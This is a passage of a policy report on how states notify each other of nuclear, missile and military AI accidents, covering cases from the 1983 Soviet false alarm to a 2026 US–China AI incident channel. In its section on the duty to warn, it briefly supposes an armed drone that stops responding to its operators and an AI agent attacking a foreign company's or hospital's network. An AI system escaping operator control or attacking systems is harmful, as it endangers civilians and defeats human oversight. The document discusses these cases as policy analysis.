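The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 had no comparable public review. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits Petrov, the duty officer, with stopping a retaliatory launch. That probably overstates his role, because his superiors would have had to act on his report and Soviet planners generally expected to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. Petrov later said he doubted that a real attack would begin with only a few missiles, and the ground radars had not confirmed one. The American officers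 had reasoned in much the same way.

The Soviet public and foreign governments did not learn of the alarm until the 1990s. Soviet engineers reportedly corrected the software despite the secrecy, but no newspaper could question the official account, and Washington could not complain as Brezhnev had. Moscow also had a serious reason to keep quiet. If the Americans had known that Soviet satellites gave false warnings of missiles, they might have expected Soviet commanders to hesitate over a real one.

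That silence may have made the following months more dangerous. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and a war scare developed in the Soviet Union. If American officials had known about the September alarm, they might have made the exercise less realistic or explained it to Moscow in advance. A secret American review later concluded that the United States might inadvertently have placed relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive obtained the review in October 2015, after trying for 12 years.

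## Two military accidents outside the treaties: Russia 2019 and India 2022

The Soviet Union could keep its 1983 false alarm secret because the error stayed inside a command post, but it could not hide the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 because the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that obliges them to warn each other of such accidents. It covers some military accidents but leaves warnings about others voluntary. An explosion near the Russian village of Nyonoksa in August 2019 was a borderline case. In March 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan by accident, and neither of the two agreements that might have required a warning applied to it.

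### The 1986 convention

The United Nations' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) contains the treaty text, which members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted in Vienna on 26 September 1986. The 1971 US–Soviet threshold depends on a risk of nuclear war, while this one depends on contamination. A state has a duty to notify if an accident meets three conditions:

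- It involves a facility or activity on the convention's list, run by the state or by people or companies under its control.
- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
- The material has crossed or may cross a border, and could matter for another state's radiological safety.

The list begins with "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which is broad enough to include a warship's reactor. It also covers fuel plants, waste sites, and the transport and storage of nuclear fuel and waste. Radioisotopes (radioactive forms of chemical elements) are included when they are used in agriculture, industry, medicine and related research, or to power space objects. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, so an accident like Palomares would create no duty under the convention, even if plutonium dust blew into another country.

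A state with a duty to notify must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly send the information it has about:

- the facility or activity involved;
- the known or suspected cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
- the amount, composition and height of the release, as far as practicable;
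- the weather and water conditions that could spread it;
- the results of environmental monitoring;
- any measures to protect people outside the site;
- how the release is likely to change over time.

The state must update this information and, as far as reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected countries. The hotline message for a nuclear accident, by contrast, contains only a promise of details. The convention also lets a state send information in confidence, which limits how the recipients may use it. Even so, these requirements would be uncomfortable for a secret weapons programme, because the composition of a release can reveal what kind of device failed.

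Article 3 covers every other nuclear accident in one sentence, under which states "may notify" others to minimise the radiological consequences. The article does not mention weapons, but weapons accidents fall under it because the list omits them.

### What the nuclear powers promised

Several governments objected to the omission. According to the IAEA's record of the conference's second meeting, one delegate regretted that the text did not explicitly include accidents with nuclear weapons. He acknowledged that governments had accepted its scope as a compromise, without unanimous agreement. The IAEA draft resolution *Notification of All Serious Nuclear Accidents* (1986) called on member states to voluntarily report the accidents the convention left out.

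In the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Soviet delegate said his country was prepared to report all nuclear accidents that risked sending radioactive material across a border. The British delegate promised to warn the IAEA and any countries likely to be affected if an accident occurred at a military installation. The American delegate pledged to voluntarily report any other nuclear accident that had, or might have, radiological effects across a border.

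Five days later, the Soviet government went further. In its *Statement Issued by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (IAEA, 1986), it welcomed recognition of the need to report "all cases of nuclear accidents", including those involving weapons and tests. In line with this, Moscow told Washington and the IAEA within days about the explosion on the submarine K-219.

India nevertheless thought the convention had "serious and inherent defects", because it did not oblige the nuclear powers to report accidents with their weapons. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1993), a collection of states' declarations, shows that India ratified the convention in 1988 only because of what it called the five powers' "solemn assurances" that they would report all accidents. Egypt and Sri Lanka also recorded these assurances, but more narrowly, as a voluntary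 readiness to report accidents that might affect other countries. Their version matches the speeches better. Italy and Saudi Arabia wanted even accidents that affected only one country to be reported, which nobody had promised.

These pledges probably don't bind anyone. A unilateral promise can create a legal duty, as the International Court of Justice showed in 1974 when it held that France's public statements had committed it to end atmospheric nuclear tests. But the American pledge expressly concerned voluntary notice, and Britain later declared only that it "would in practice" notify. Most of the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union and the United States, also rejected the convention's procedure for taking disputes to arbitration or the court without their agreement. Russia inherited the Soviet position along with the treaty.

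### The explosion near Nyonoksa

At about 9 a.m. on 8 August 2019, an explosion killed five Russian specialists at a navy test range on the White Sea. Reports of the number injured range from three to six. An unnamed medical worker said that two of the injured died of radiation sickness on the way to Moscow, but it is unclear whether the official total includes them.

The official explanation changed several times:

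| Date in 2019 | What Russian officials said or did |
|---|---|
| 8 August | The defence ministry reported that a liquid-fuelled rocket engine had exploded, killing two people, and that radiation was normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation. |
| 10 August | Rosatom, the state nuclear company, said that five of its employees had died while working on an "isotope power source" for a rocket engine. |
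| 13–14 August | The authorities announced an evacuation of Nyonoksa, then cancelled it. The regional governor called it a routine measure. |
| 26 August | A Russian diplomat in Vienna, Aleksei Karpov, linked the accident to weapons that Russia was developing in response to the American withdrawal from a missile defence treaty. |
| 21 November | President Vladimir Putin told the families of the dead that the men had been testing an "unparalleled" weapon. |
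| 22 November | Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the findings of the investigation would stay secret. |

Russia's weather service later reported that radiation had risen to between 4 and 16 times the normal level at six of its eight stations in Severodvinsk, 47 kilometres from the explosion. It peaked at 1.78 microsieverts an hour and returned to normal within two and a half hours. Someone outdoors at the peak level for that whole time would have received less than five microsieverts, which is less than the average daily dose from natural sources. The health risk in the city was therefore very small, but residents rushed to buy iodine, which can protect the thyroid after a nuclear accident.

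The people who treated the casualties faced a greater risk. Nobody warned the staff of the regional hospital in Arkhangelsk that three of the injured had been exposed to radiation, and the staff wore no protective clothing. Officials later flew some of the staff to Moscow, where tests found radioactive caesium in one doctor, and made medical workers sign non-disclosure agreements. In late August a journalist measured radiation at 15 times the natural level on the shore near the village, 150 metres from a damaged, unfenced platform. The convention would not have helped the doctors or the villagers, because it covers only warnings to other states.

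### How outsiders worked out the cause

Norway's infrasound station at Bardufoss, which records sound too low for people to hear, registered an explosion at the same time. Seismic instruments also picked it up, so it must have happened on the ground or on water. Observers noticed that two unusual ships had been at the range, a Rosatom vessel that carries nuclear waste and a salvage ship with heavy cranes. In satellite pictures, the range shared features with two other sites where Russia had tested the Burevestnik, a cruise missile meant to be powered by a small nuclear reactor.

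Russia's own weather service published the most revealing evidence, a list of radioactive substances it had found in Severodvinsk, including strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. These form when atoms split, and some decay within hours. An ordinary isotope battery uses the heat of slowly decaying material and would not contain them in significant amounts. Nils Bøhmer, a Norwegian nuclear safety expert, concluded that a reactor must have been involved.

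Experts disagreed about which weapon it was. Jeffrey Lewis and Ankit Panda, two American specialists, suspected the Burevestnik. James Acton and Ian Williams doubted that Russia had the money and technology to field such a missile, and Michael Kofman thought another system was more likely. On 12 August President Trump suggested on Twitter that a Burevestnik test had failed. In October Thomas DiNanno, an American diplomat, told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering one of these missiles from the seabed, where it had lain since a failed test in early 2018. DiNanno's account fits the salvage ship and the isotopes, but the United States published no evidence that would let others check it.

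In the days after the accident, several Russian stations also stopped sending radiation data to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests. The operators cited communication problems, but Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was voluntary because the test ban treaty is not in force. The communication problems may have been real, but several failures within days of a secret accident were bound to look deliberate. The missing data did little to protect the secret, since the weather service's list of isotopes was already enough to undermine Russia's account.

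### Whether Russia had to notify anyone

Whether the accident met the first condition depends on which account is true. If the explosion destroyed an isotope power source for a rocket engine, the accident was probably outside the convention, which covers such sources only in space objects. The convention also mentions research, but only research related to agriculture, industry and medicine, so that would be a weak basis for including the accident. If the device was a reactor, the convention covers it, because it applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and has no exception for weapons or experiments. Russia's official account, that the device was an isotope source, therefore probably put the accident outside the convention, though there is no evidence that officials chose it for that reason.

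The explosion clearly met the second condition, because radioactive material reached Severodvinsk. The third condition is the hardest to meet. Finland, the nearest foreign country, is more than 400 kilometres from Nyonoksa. In the days after the explosion, an air filter in Norway, about 800 kilometres away, caught a tiny amount of radioactive iodine, but the Norwegian authorities could not identify its source, and they detect iodine six to eight times in a normal year. Such traces had no significance for anyone's safety.

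The convention also covers accidents that "may" send dangerous material abroad. In the first hours, officials might not have known how much had escaped or which way the wind would carry it. A cautious government would have warned its neighbours at once and reassured them later. But once the readings had returned to normal that morning, Russia had a strong argument that it did not have to notify anyone. The voluntary Soviet pledge of 1986 had a similar condition about borders, so it would not clearly have applied either. Russia does not appear to have sent a notice under the convention, and it probably broke no binding rule.

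Putin defended the secrecy by saying that the work involved advanced weapons, and officials insisted that the public was safe. Both arguments have some merit, since radiation in Severodvinsk was low and every nuclear power conceals its weapons designs, but neither justified leaving the hospital uninformed. A short message to neighbouring countries with the time, place and radiation readings would also have revealed less about the weapon than the isotope list did.

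### The missile that landed in Pakistan

At 6:43 p.m. on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air defence centre detected a fast object over India. According to the Pakistani military, it suddenly changed course and entered Pakistan's airspace. It crashed at 6:50 p.m. near Mian Channu in Punjab province, about 124 kilometres inside the country, damaging property but killing nobody. Specialists identified it as a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, which can carry a warhead of 200 to 300 kilograms. Pakistan said this one was unarmed.

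India did not warn Pakistan. The two countries had hotlines between their senior military operations officers and between their foreign ministries, but neither government appears to have used them that evening. Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, announced the incident on 10 March and asked India to explain it. The next day Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad. India's Ministry of Defence then admitted, about two days after the launch, that it had accidentally fired a missile during routine maintenance. It blamed a "technical malfunction", called the incident "deeply regrettable" and ordered a high-level inquiry.

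On 15 March India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that the country's missile systems were safe and reliable and that the government was reviewing its procedures. On 23 August the Indian Air Force announced that an inquiry had found that three officers departed from standard procedures, and that the government had dismissed them. The explanation had changed from equipment failure to operator error. When one of the officers challenged his dismissal in court, the government reportedly argued that the crew had known that the missiles were still connected to the launch circuits and had failed to prevent the launch. The government has not published the inquiry's report, so outsiders cannot tell why the equipment allowed this mistake.

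India's silence was dangerous because Pakistan had only minutes to judge whether an attack had begun. According to press reports at the time, Pakistani forces prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because something about the Indian missile's flight seemed wrong.

### Why neither agreement required a warning

India and Pakistan had signed two agreements that seem relevant. The first, dated 3 October 2005, requires each side to give notice before it tests any land- or sea-launched, surface-to-surface ballistic missile, according to the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012), which reproduces the text. The Hindu's *India, Pakistan sign accord on pre-notification of missile tests* (2005) gave the notice period as at least 72 hours.

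The Hindu also reported that the duty to give notice applied only to tests within 40 kilometres of the border or the Line of Control, which divides the disputed region of Kashmir. The article that creates the duty contains no such limit. The notification form published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2005) requires the sender to confirm that the launch site, trajectory and impact area comply with two other articles. The 40-kilometre limit is more likely to be one of the restrictions those articles place on tests than a condition for giving notice.

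The agreement did not apply to the 2022 missile. It covers only ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel early and then coast along an arc, and the BrahMos is a cruise missile, which flies under power through the atmosphere. It also requires notice only of tests that a state "intends to undertake", and the launch was an accident. Adding cruise missiles to the agreement would still leave out accidental launches, because a state cannot give three days' notice of a launch it did not plan.

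This narrow scope was clear from the start. India tested two air defence missiles on the day of the signing, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn pointed out that the agreement did not cover them. An Indian minister had told Parliament that the aim was to increase mutual confidence and make each side's intentions predictable and transparent. That aim is sensible for tests but does not help with an unintended launch.

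The second agreement, signed in February 2007, does cover accidents. Its text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs as *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, begins by recognising that both countries have command systems to guard against accidents with nuclear weapons. The agreement requires each country to notify the other immediately of any nuclear weapons accident that could create a risk of radioactive fallout or nuclear war, according to Down To Earth's *India, Pakistan sign `transperancy treaty`* (2007).

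An unarmed stray missile falls below the threshold because the accident must relate to nuclear weapons as well as create a risk of nuclear war. Between two nuclear-armed rivals, such a missile arguably creates that risk, since the other side may fear that it carries a nuclear warhead, but this fear does not make the accident one that relates to nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this problem in 1976, when they prepared a hotline message for a missile without a nuclear weapon that flies in a worrying direction.

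The 2007 agreement may not have been in force when the missile landed. The two governments extended it in 2012 and again in 2017. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the new period as 2017 to 2022. The previous period had ended on 20 February, so this one would have run out 17 days before the missile landed. There seems to have been no public announcement of a further extension. The agreement's scope matters more, because it would not have required a warning even if it was still in force.

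Both agreements grew out of a memorandum that the two countries signed in Lahore in February 1999. It committed them to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could create a risk of fallout or nuclear war. Its wording was broader than that of the later agreements because it did not expressly require the incident to involve a nuclear weapon. Pakistan could therefore have argued that India had broken this earlier promise. India could have replied that the memorandum was a political commitment, that the 2007 agreement had replaced this part of it, and that an unarmed missile had created no real risk of nuclear war. An armed drone that crossed the border because of a software error would raise the same argument, and neither of the later agreements would settle it.

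### How India and Pakistan defended their conduct

India said the launch was an accident and that it had expressed regret, investigated the cause and punished those responsible. Few states publicly dismiss officers over a failure in a sensitive weapons programme, and the inquiry took less than six months. India's explanation for its delay in telling Pakistan was less convincing. Singh told parliament that the government had learned only later that the missile had landed in Pakistan. That could explain some hours of silence, but the air force must have known almost at once that a missile had left its launcher. A call that evening would have told Pakistan little that its radar had not already shown.

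Pakistan stressed its restraint and asked why India had acknowledged the incident only after Pakistan announced it. It also asked whether Indian crews routinely kept missiles ready to fire during maintenance, and why this one had not destroyed itself in flight. It wanted a joint inquiry because the missile had landed on its territory and it did not trust India to investigate itself. Pakistan could also have used the hotline to ask what had happened, and it is not clear why it didn't.

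India did not agree to a joint inquiry, which would have given Pakistani officers a close view of how its missile units work, and no treaty required it to. In August 2022 Pakistan rejected the Indian findings as inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry. In the conflict of May 2025, India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistan, which will make it harder for Pakistani officers to assume that the next missile is an accident.

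## Passing secret information abroad: disclosure rules and the duty to warn

An American official may legally tell another government about a failure in a secret AI programme if someone with authority over the information approves. For a military programme, that is usually a disclosure official in the organisation that produced the information. Telling a rival such as China would normally require an exception from the Secretary of Defense, his deputy or a committee that acts for them. For an intelligence programme, the agency's head or a senior officer decides, and the president can also order a release. None of these people has a general duty to report such failures abroad. An engineer who told a foreign embassy about a failure without approval would probably be committing a crime.

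### Who decides

Foreign disclosure is the authorised release of classified information to another government. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) sets out the procedure for military secrets. The department's *Disclosure of Atomic Information to Foreign Governments and Regional Defense Organizations* (2020) still refers readers to the 1992 directive for everything except nuclear secrets. The 1992 directive carries out the National Disclosure Policy, which the Marine Corps Association's *Foreign Disclosure* calls the "holy writ" of disclosure officials. Only officials who need the policy receive it, so outsiders cannot check the highest classification level each country may see.

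Military commands have foreign disclosure officers, who may release some kinds of information themselves and must ask other organisations about the rest. Officials may release only what their own part of the Defense Department produced. The Secretary of Defense, his deputy or the National Military Information Disclosure Policy Committee can grant exceptions to the policy. The committee reports each year to the National Security Council on the exceptions it has approved. Staff must record every disclosure and refusal in a central database, so an oversight body could in principle check what the department had told other countries about its failures.

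*Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, leaves decisions about sharing intelligence abroad to agency heads and the disclosure officers below them, all of whom must be government officials. A contractor who maintains a program's software therefore cannot approve a release. An agency generally has seven working days to answer a routine request and must explain a refusal in writing. The Director settles disputes that the agencies cannot settle themselves.

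The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign disclosure of classified information* lets one agency share another's classified information abroad with that agency's consent or at the president's direction. Presidents also claim constitutional power over classified information, and George W. Bush objected on this ground to parts of a 2004 intelligence law (Congressional Research Service, 2022). In an emergency, a president could therefore explain an accident to a foreign leader by phone without waiting for a committee's approval.

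### The tests for sharing

Officials apply similar tests to military information and intelligence:

| Question | Military information | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Does sharing fit American policy? | It must fit foreign policy and military objectives | It must fit foreign policy and national security goals |
| What does the United States gain? | Benefits at least equal to the value of the information | An identifiable benefit |
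| Will the recipient keep it secret? | It must protect the information about as well as the United States does | The same, but in exceptional cases officials may accept weaker protection if the benefit outweighs the likely damage |
| How much may officials share? | Only what the purpose requires | Generally for a specific purpose and a limited time |

All these tests concern American interests. Officials do not have to consider whether the other country needs the information for its own safety, although they could count avoiding a war as a benefit to the United States.

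Before receiving military information, a foreign government must also agree to use it only for the stated purpose, keep it from third countries and report any leak. Allies normally accept these conditions in a general security agreement. American officials need approval even to propose an arrangement that could lead to disclosure, because the department does not want to raise false hopes. Diplomats would therefore need permission before offering to exchange details of secret AI failures.

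The 1992 directive does not authorise officials to release information that a private company owns unless the company consents or a law allows it. If a commercial frontier model made the mistake, the Pentagon could probably tell an ally what happened but might need the developer's permission to explain how the model works.

### How officials cut a report down

A report often contains a useful warning alongside details that would expose its source. Intelligence officers solve this with a "tearline", a version of the report that gives the substance without the sensitive details. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires the short version to be consistent with the original. For the ambulance error, the two versions might look like this:

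| Original | Tearline |
|---|---|
| Names the software and its version | "American software that helps to identify vehicles" |
| Identifies the satellite and the time it took the image | Omitted |
| Explains that low sunlight made the ambulance's roof look like a gun mount | "The software may mistake ambulances for armed trucks in low sunlight" |
| Gives the error rate in 40,000 test images | "Confirm each vehicle with a second source before acting" |

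An allied drone crew could act on the right-hand column at once, but an engineer could not use it to repair the software. An adversary could also learn from it that low sunlight is a good time to disguise a vehicle. Officials might delete the detail about sunlight for some recipients, although it is the most useful part of the warning.

A government office that wants a tearline may suggest the wording, but the agency that wrote the original must approve it. The agency should normally respond within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or the United States. The faster deadline does not apply to threats only to foreigners.

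### Extra limits on nuclear weapons data

The Atomic Energy Act places tighter limits on "Restricted Data", which includes secret information about the design of nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, the president must find that sharing it will not create an unreasonable risk, and the two countries need a formal agreement for cooperation. The U.S. Code's *Cooperation with other nations* bars cooperation until the countries have settled its terms.

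The United States may share design data for improving another country's nuclear weapons only if that country contributes substantially to mutual defence and has already made substantial progress with its own nuclear weapons. Britain is the main beneficiary. Since October 1994, the president has also been able to share data with other states for four purposes: controlling nuclear materials, controlling and accounting for weapons, verifying treaties and setting classification standards. Because these do not include accident prevention, American officials would have had difficulty telling Moscow about the arming switches in the Goldsboro bombs, unless they counted safety as part of controlling weapons.

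These limits affect notifications less than explanations, because a hotline message can report an accident without describing a weapon. They would apply to a report of an AI failure only if the report contained Restricted Data, as it might if the software monitored the condition of warheads.

### Telling Britain

Suppose the drone crew did fire, and investigators traced the mistake to the recognition software. British crews are about to start using the same software. An American official who wanted to warn them would go through these steps:

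1. **Find the owners.** The crew's account belongs to their service, and the software's records belong to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Each must approve the release of its own part. The software's developer may also have a say.
2. **Apply the tests.** Britain would probably pass. It fights alongside American forces and has long-standing arrangements for protecting American secrets. The United States would also benefit, because British crews could report errors in return.
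3. **Check the limits.** The permitted level of secrecy depends on the country and the type of information. A fault in equipment already in service falls into a different category from one in a research project, which may be harder to share.
4. **Prepare the report.** Officials remove the satellite details and anything that came from a third country, unless that country has agreed in writing to its release.
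5. **Send and record it.** The report goes through official channels to people with British clearances and a need to know, and staff log the decision.

In actual or imminent hostilities, the regional American commander can skip most of this procedure and give an allied force information up to top secret when joint operations require it. The commander then informs the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the disclosure committee can limit further sharing.

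Britain could therefore get a much fuller account than the public, as its investigators did after the Tornado was shot down. But an American official would first have to decide that the fault was worth reporting. The United States would probably not share a confidential witness statement from the safety investigation.

### Telling China

Suppose the software mistakes a Chinese navy supply ship in the Gulf of Oman for an Iranian vessel, and an American crew fires at it. The commanders of nearby Chinese warships may have only minutes to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

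An ordinary disclosure official could not approve a detailed report to China. Preventing a clash would serve an American purpose, but China does not appear to have a general security agreement with the United States, and officials could hardly assume that it would protect the information. Chinese engineers could use a description of the fault to disguise their own ships. The Pentagon's part of the report would therefore need an exception from the Secretary, his deputy or the disclosure committee, and the request would have to identify the disclosure criteria that China did not meet.

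The geospatial agency's part raises another problem, because ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* generally bars giving a country intelligence about itself, such as giving China a satellite image of a Chinese ship. The Director of National Intelligence could approve the release if it had a clear and overriding benefit to the United States, after consulting the agency and, if appropriate, referring the matter to the National Security Council.

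ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* allows the head of an agency to give intelligence to a government that could not normally receive it, if there is an imminent threat to life and the usual procedure would take too long. The agency must share as little as possible and report what it did within 24 hours, or as soon as the emergency permits, and no later than 30 days afterwards. The examples in the guidance mention American, allied and friendly lives but not those of a rival's sailors, though this would probably not matter here because Chinese retaliation would also endanger American crews. The emergency procedure does not cover military information, so officials would still need an exception to share it.

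The simplest solution is a message with no secrets in it. It could state that an American crew had fired by mistake, give the time and place, and add that other drones had stopped flying. China would already know where its ship was hit. Senior officials could approve such a message quickly, and the president could send it himself. Officials could decide later how much to reveal about the cause, if anything.

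If a Chinese system made the mistake, Chinese officials would also need approval. China's law on state secrets requires agencies to get permission from higher authorities before giving secrets to foreigners, and to sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The armed forces have their own secrecy regulations. Little is public about how the military would handle an accident.

### The duty to warn

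The intelligence agencies have a duty to warn endangered people, including foreigners. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*, on 21 July 2015. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) traces the principle back at least several decades.

The duty begins when an agency has "credible and specific" information that people may soon face deliberate killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The threat must be "directed at" them. A threat to a building or other location also counts. The agency must warn either the intended victims or whoever is responsible for protecting them, which can mean a foreign government. A senior officer checks that the information is credible and specific enough for a meaningful warning. A different officer should decide whether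 to waive the duty. Agencies may do so if:

- the victim or the victim's protectors already know about the threat;
- the victim is at risk only because of taking part in an insurgency or other armed conflict;
- there is good reason to believe that the victim is a terrorist, drug trafficker or violent criminal;
- a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources or operations;
- the information came from a foreign partner whose people or operations a warning would unduly endanger;
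- there is no reasonable way to deliver the warning.

If none of these reasons applies, agencies should give the warning when in doubt. They prepare an unclassified tearline where possible, and may deliver it anonymously if that is the only way to protect a source. They must record the warnings they give and their reasons for waiving the duty.

The duty has weak legal force. The directive gives victims no right to sue, and a later Director could change it without asking Congress. A related statute, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*, covers warnings to Americans inside the United States but not to foreigners abroad. The directive was still on the Federation of American Scientists' list of intelligence directives in July 2026, with no amendment noted.

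### The warnings to Iran and Russia

On 3 January 2024, two bombs killed about 90 people in the Iranian city of Kerman at a commemoration of Qasem Soleimani, a general whom the United States had killed four years earlier. Iranian politicians initially blamed Israel and the United States, but the terrorist group Islamic State claimed responsibility. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington had privately warned Iran before the attack. American officials said they had followed the duty to warn, that the information had been specific enough to help Iran prevent the bombing or reduce the casualties, and that Iran had not replied. No independent account shows what the message contained or what Iranian officials did with it.

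Two months later, American officials learned of a planned attack in Moscow. On 7 March the US embassy publicly advised Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for the next 48 hours. Washington also warned the Russian authorities privately. On 19 March President Putin dismissed the public warnings as provocative and compared them to blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow. Islamic State again claimed responsibility.

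Russian security officials later acknowledged that they had received American information but called it too general to identify the attackers. The Washington Post reported that the warning had named the concert hall as a possible target. Both accounts could be true, because a warning can name a place without naming the attackers. Both governments had reason to defend their conduct, and neither has published the message.

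Hostility probably made Moscow less receptive, but it can't be the whole explanation. In December 2017 Putin thanked President Trump for CIA information that had helped Russia stop an attack in St Petersburg. Relations were poor then too, though much better than in 2024. Reuters reported that Iran, a friendly government, had also warned Russia before the Crocus attack, apparently without specific details. The 48-hour limit in the embassy's notice may also have made it seem that the danger had passed.

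In both cases American officials warned a hostile government without publicly identifying their source. They could share the information because it concerned a common enemy and exposed no American mistake.

### Whether the duty covers harm from one's own system

The directive is written for agencies that discover other people's plots. It refers to "intended" victims and defines intentional killing as deliberate killing. A government that knows its own forces are about to kill the wrong people can stop the attack, so it does not normally need to warn the people at risk. The law of war separately requires warnings to civilians before some deliberate attacks, when circumstances permit.

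However, the directive does not expressly limit the duty to threats from outsiders. It covers "serious bodily injury", and its definitions do not require the injury to be deliberate. If an armed drone stopped responding to its operators and flew towards a village that its software had mistaken for a military camp, an intelligence agency that knew this would have specific information about an impending danger to a group of people. One could argue that the software had "directed" the threat at them, even though no person intended it. The argument is weaker if the drone simply crashes, because nothing was aimed at the victims.

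The duty to warn would not cover a fault that might cause harm one day. An agency that discovered its software confused ambulances with trucks would have no particular victim to warn and no impending attack to warn them about. The waiver for defence operations would also give a cautious official a reason to stay silent. In the case of the supply ship in the Gulf of Oman, the duty would come too late to help the sailors its crew had already hit, and the directive does not require anyone to explain an attack afterwards.

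It is also unclear whether the duty to warn covers damage to computer systems. The blog emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks* (2015) argued that the National Security Agency had secretly interpreted "serious bodily harm" in another context to include threats to property. If agencies applied that reading to Directive 191, they might have to warn a foreign company that an AI agent was attacking its network. The directive's definition covers only injuries that create a substantial risk of death or cause serious, permanent disfigurement or impairment, so the case for a warning would be much stronger if the agent attacked a hospital's network.

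### The US–Russian warhead safety exchanges

Rivals can also share safety knowledge without reporting particular accidents, as American and Russian weapons scientists did in the 1990s. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) records the recollections of people on both sides.

The work grew out of American help with transporting and dismantling Soviet weapons. In 1992 Rady Ilkaev, from one of Russia's two main weapons laboratories, visited Sandia, the American laboratory that had investigated Goldsboro. He recalled that after the Chernobyl disaster most Russian weapons specialists wanted technical safeguards to reduce the influence of human error, and that the United States was ahead in this field. The two sides worked on containers to protect nuclear material in a crash or fire. In July 1993 six Americans met about 30 Russians in Yekaterinburg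 to plan workshops on risk assessment and transport security. By the end of September, 40 projects, together worth $500,000, were under way.

David Nokes, who led the Sandia work, said American officials chose safety and security because they were meaningful subjects that avoided problems with classification. Lev Ryabev, a former Russian nuclear official, stressed that both sides had to benefit, because a one-sided exchange would have caused suspicion. Money was also a factor, since the Russian laboratories were short of it.

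According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, both sides treated the workshops as an interim step until their governments could agree on a formal framework. The U.S. and Russian governments signed that framework, *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994), in Moscow on 16 December. It covered safety during dismantlement, external means of protecting warheads, and criteria for publishing information about warhead design. The two sides could exchange only unclassified information, though either could mark it as sensitive and limit who saw it. A committee of officials from both countries had to approve the programme by consensus.

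According to the preamble, an accident involving warheads "could lead to severe consequences", but the agreement did not require either side to report one. Russian engineers could learn how to build a stronger container without hearing about the accidents that had shown the need for it. Leaving out accident reports made the exchange politically possible but limited what each side could learn, because a general lecture on safe switches is less persuasive than an account of a switch that failed. The agreement had a renewable five-year term and appears to have lapsed in the mid-2000s.

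### NATO's munitions safety centre

Allies do exchange accident reports. NATO's Munitions Safety Information Analysis Center (MSIAC), which its member countries fund and direct, helps them prevent accidents with their own ammunition and explosives. It grew out of a smaller centre for munitions designed not to explode in a fire or collision. *NATO Insensitive Munitions Information Center (NIMIC) formed* records that the earlier centre had ten members in the mid-1990s, including Australia, which is not in NATO and needed a special exception. Large countries such as France paid two shares of the cost and smaller ones paid one.

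The centre's accident database contains more than 16,200 reports, according to MSIAC. Each report can include the date and place, the type of munition, the cause, the damage and the number of people killed or injured. All countries use the same format, so a Dutch official can search for British accidents with a similar shell. Only government employees from contributing countries have access. This rule gives other countries a reason to contribute, and it seems to have worked. MSIAC's *Accident Reporting 2015* listed five contributors, and there are now nine.

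The arrangement suits ammunition because many armies store similar explosives, and a report on a warehouse fire usually reveals little about how a weapon performs in battle. A report on an AI targeting error would reveal more, since an enemy would try to create the conditions that confuse the software. The centre would learn of an AI failure only if the failure caused a munitions accident and a member chose to report it. Neither Russia nor China contributes to the database, so it offers no way to warn a rival.

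## The US–China AI incident channel of 2026

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. It appears to be the first such agreement between rival powers specifically about AI. Each government's official text has one sentence on the channel, and by early December neither had publicly said which events would call for a message.

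### The talks of 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI risks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The delegations met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

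The two sides also wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the White House and the State Department led the talks for the United States and focused on safety and national security. Chinese officials saw the talks more as a way to stabilise overall relations, much like earlier talks on climate change.

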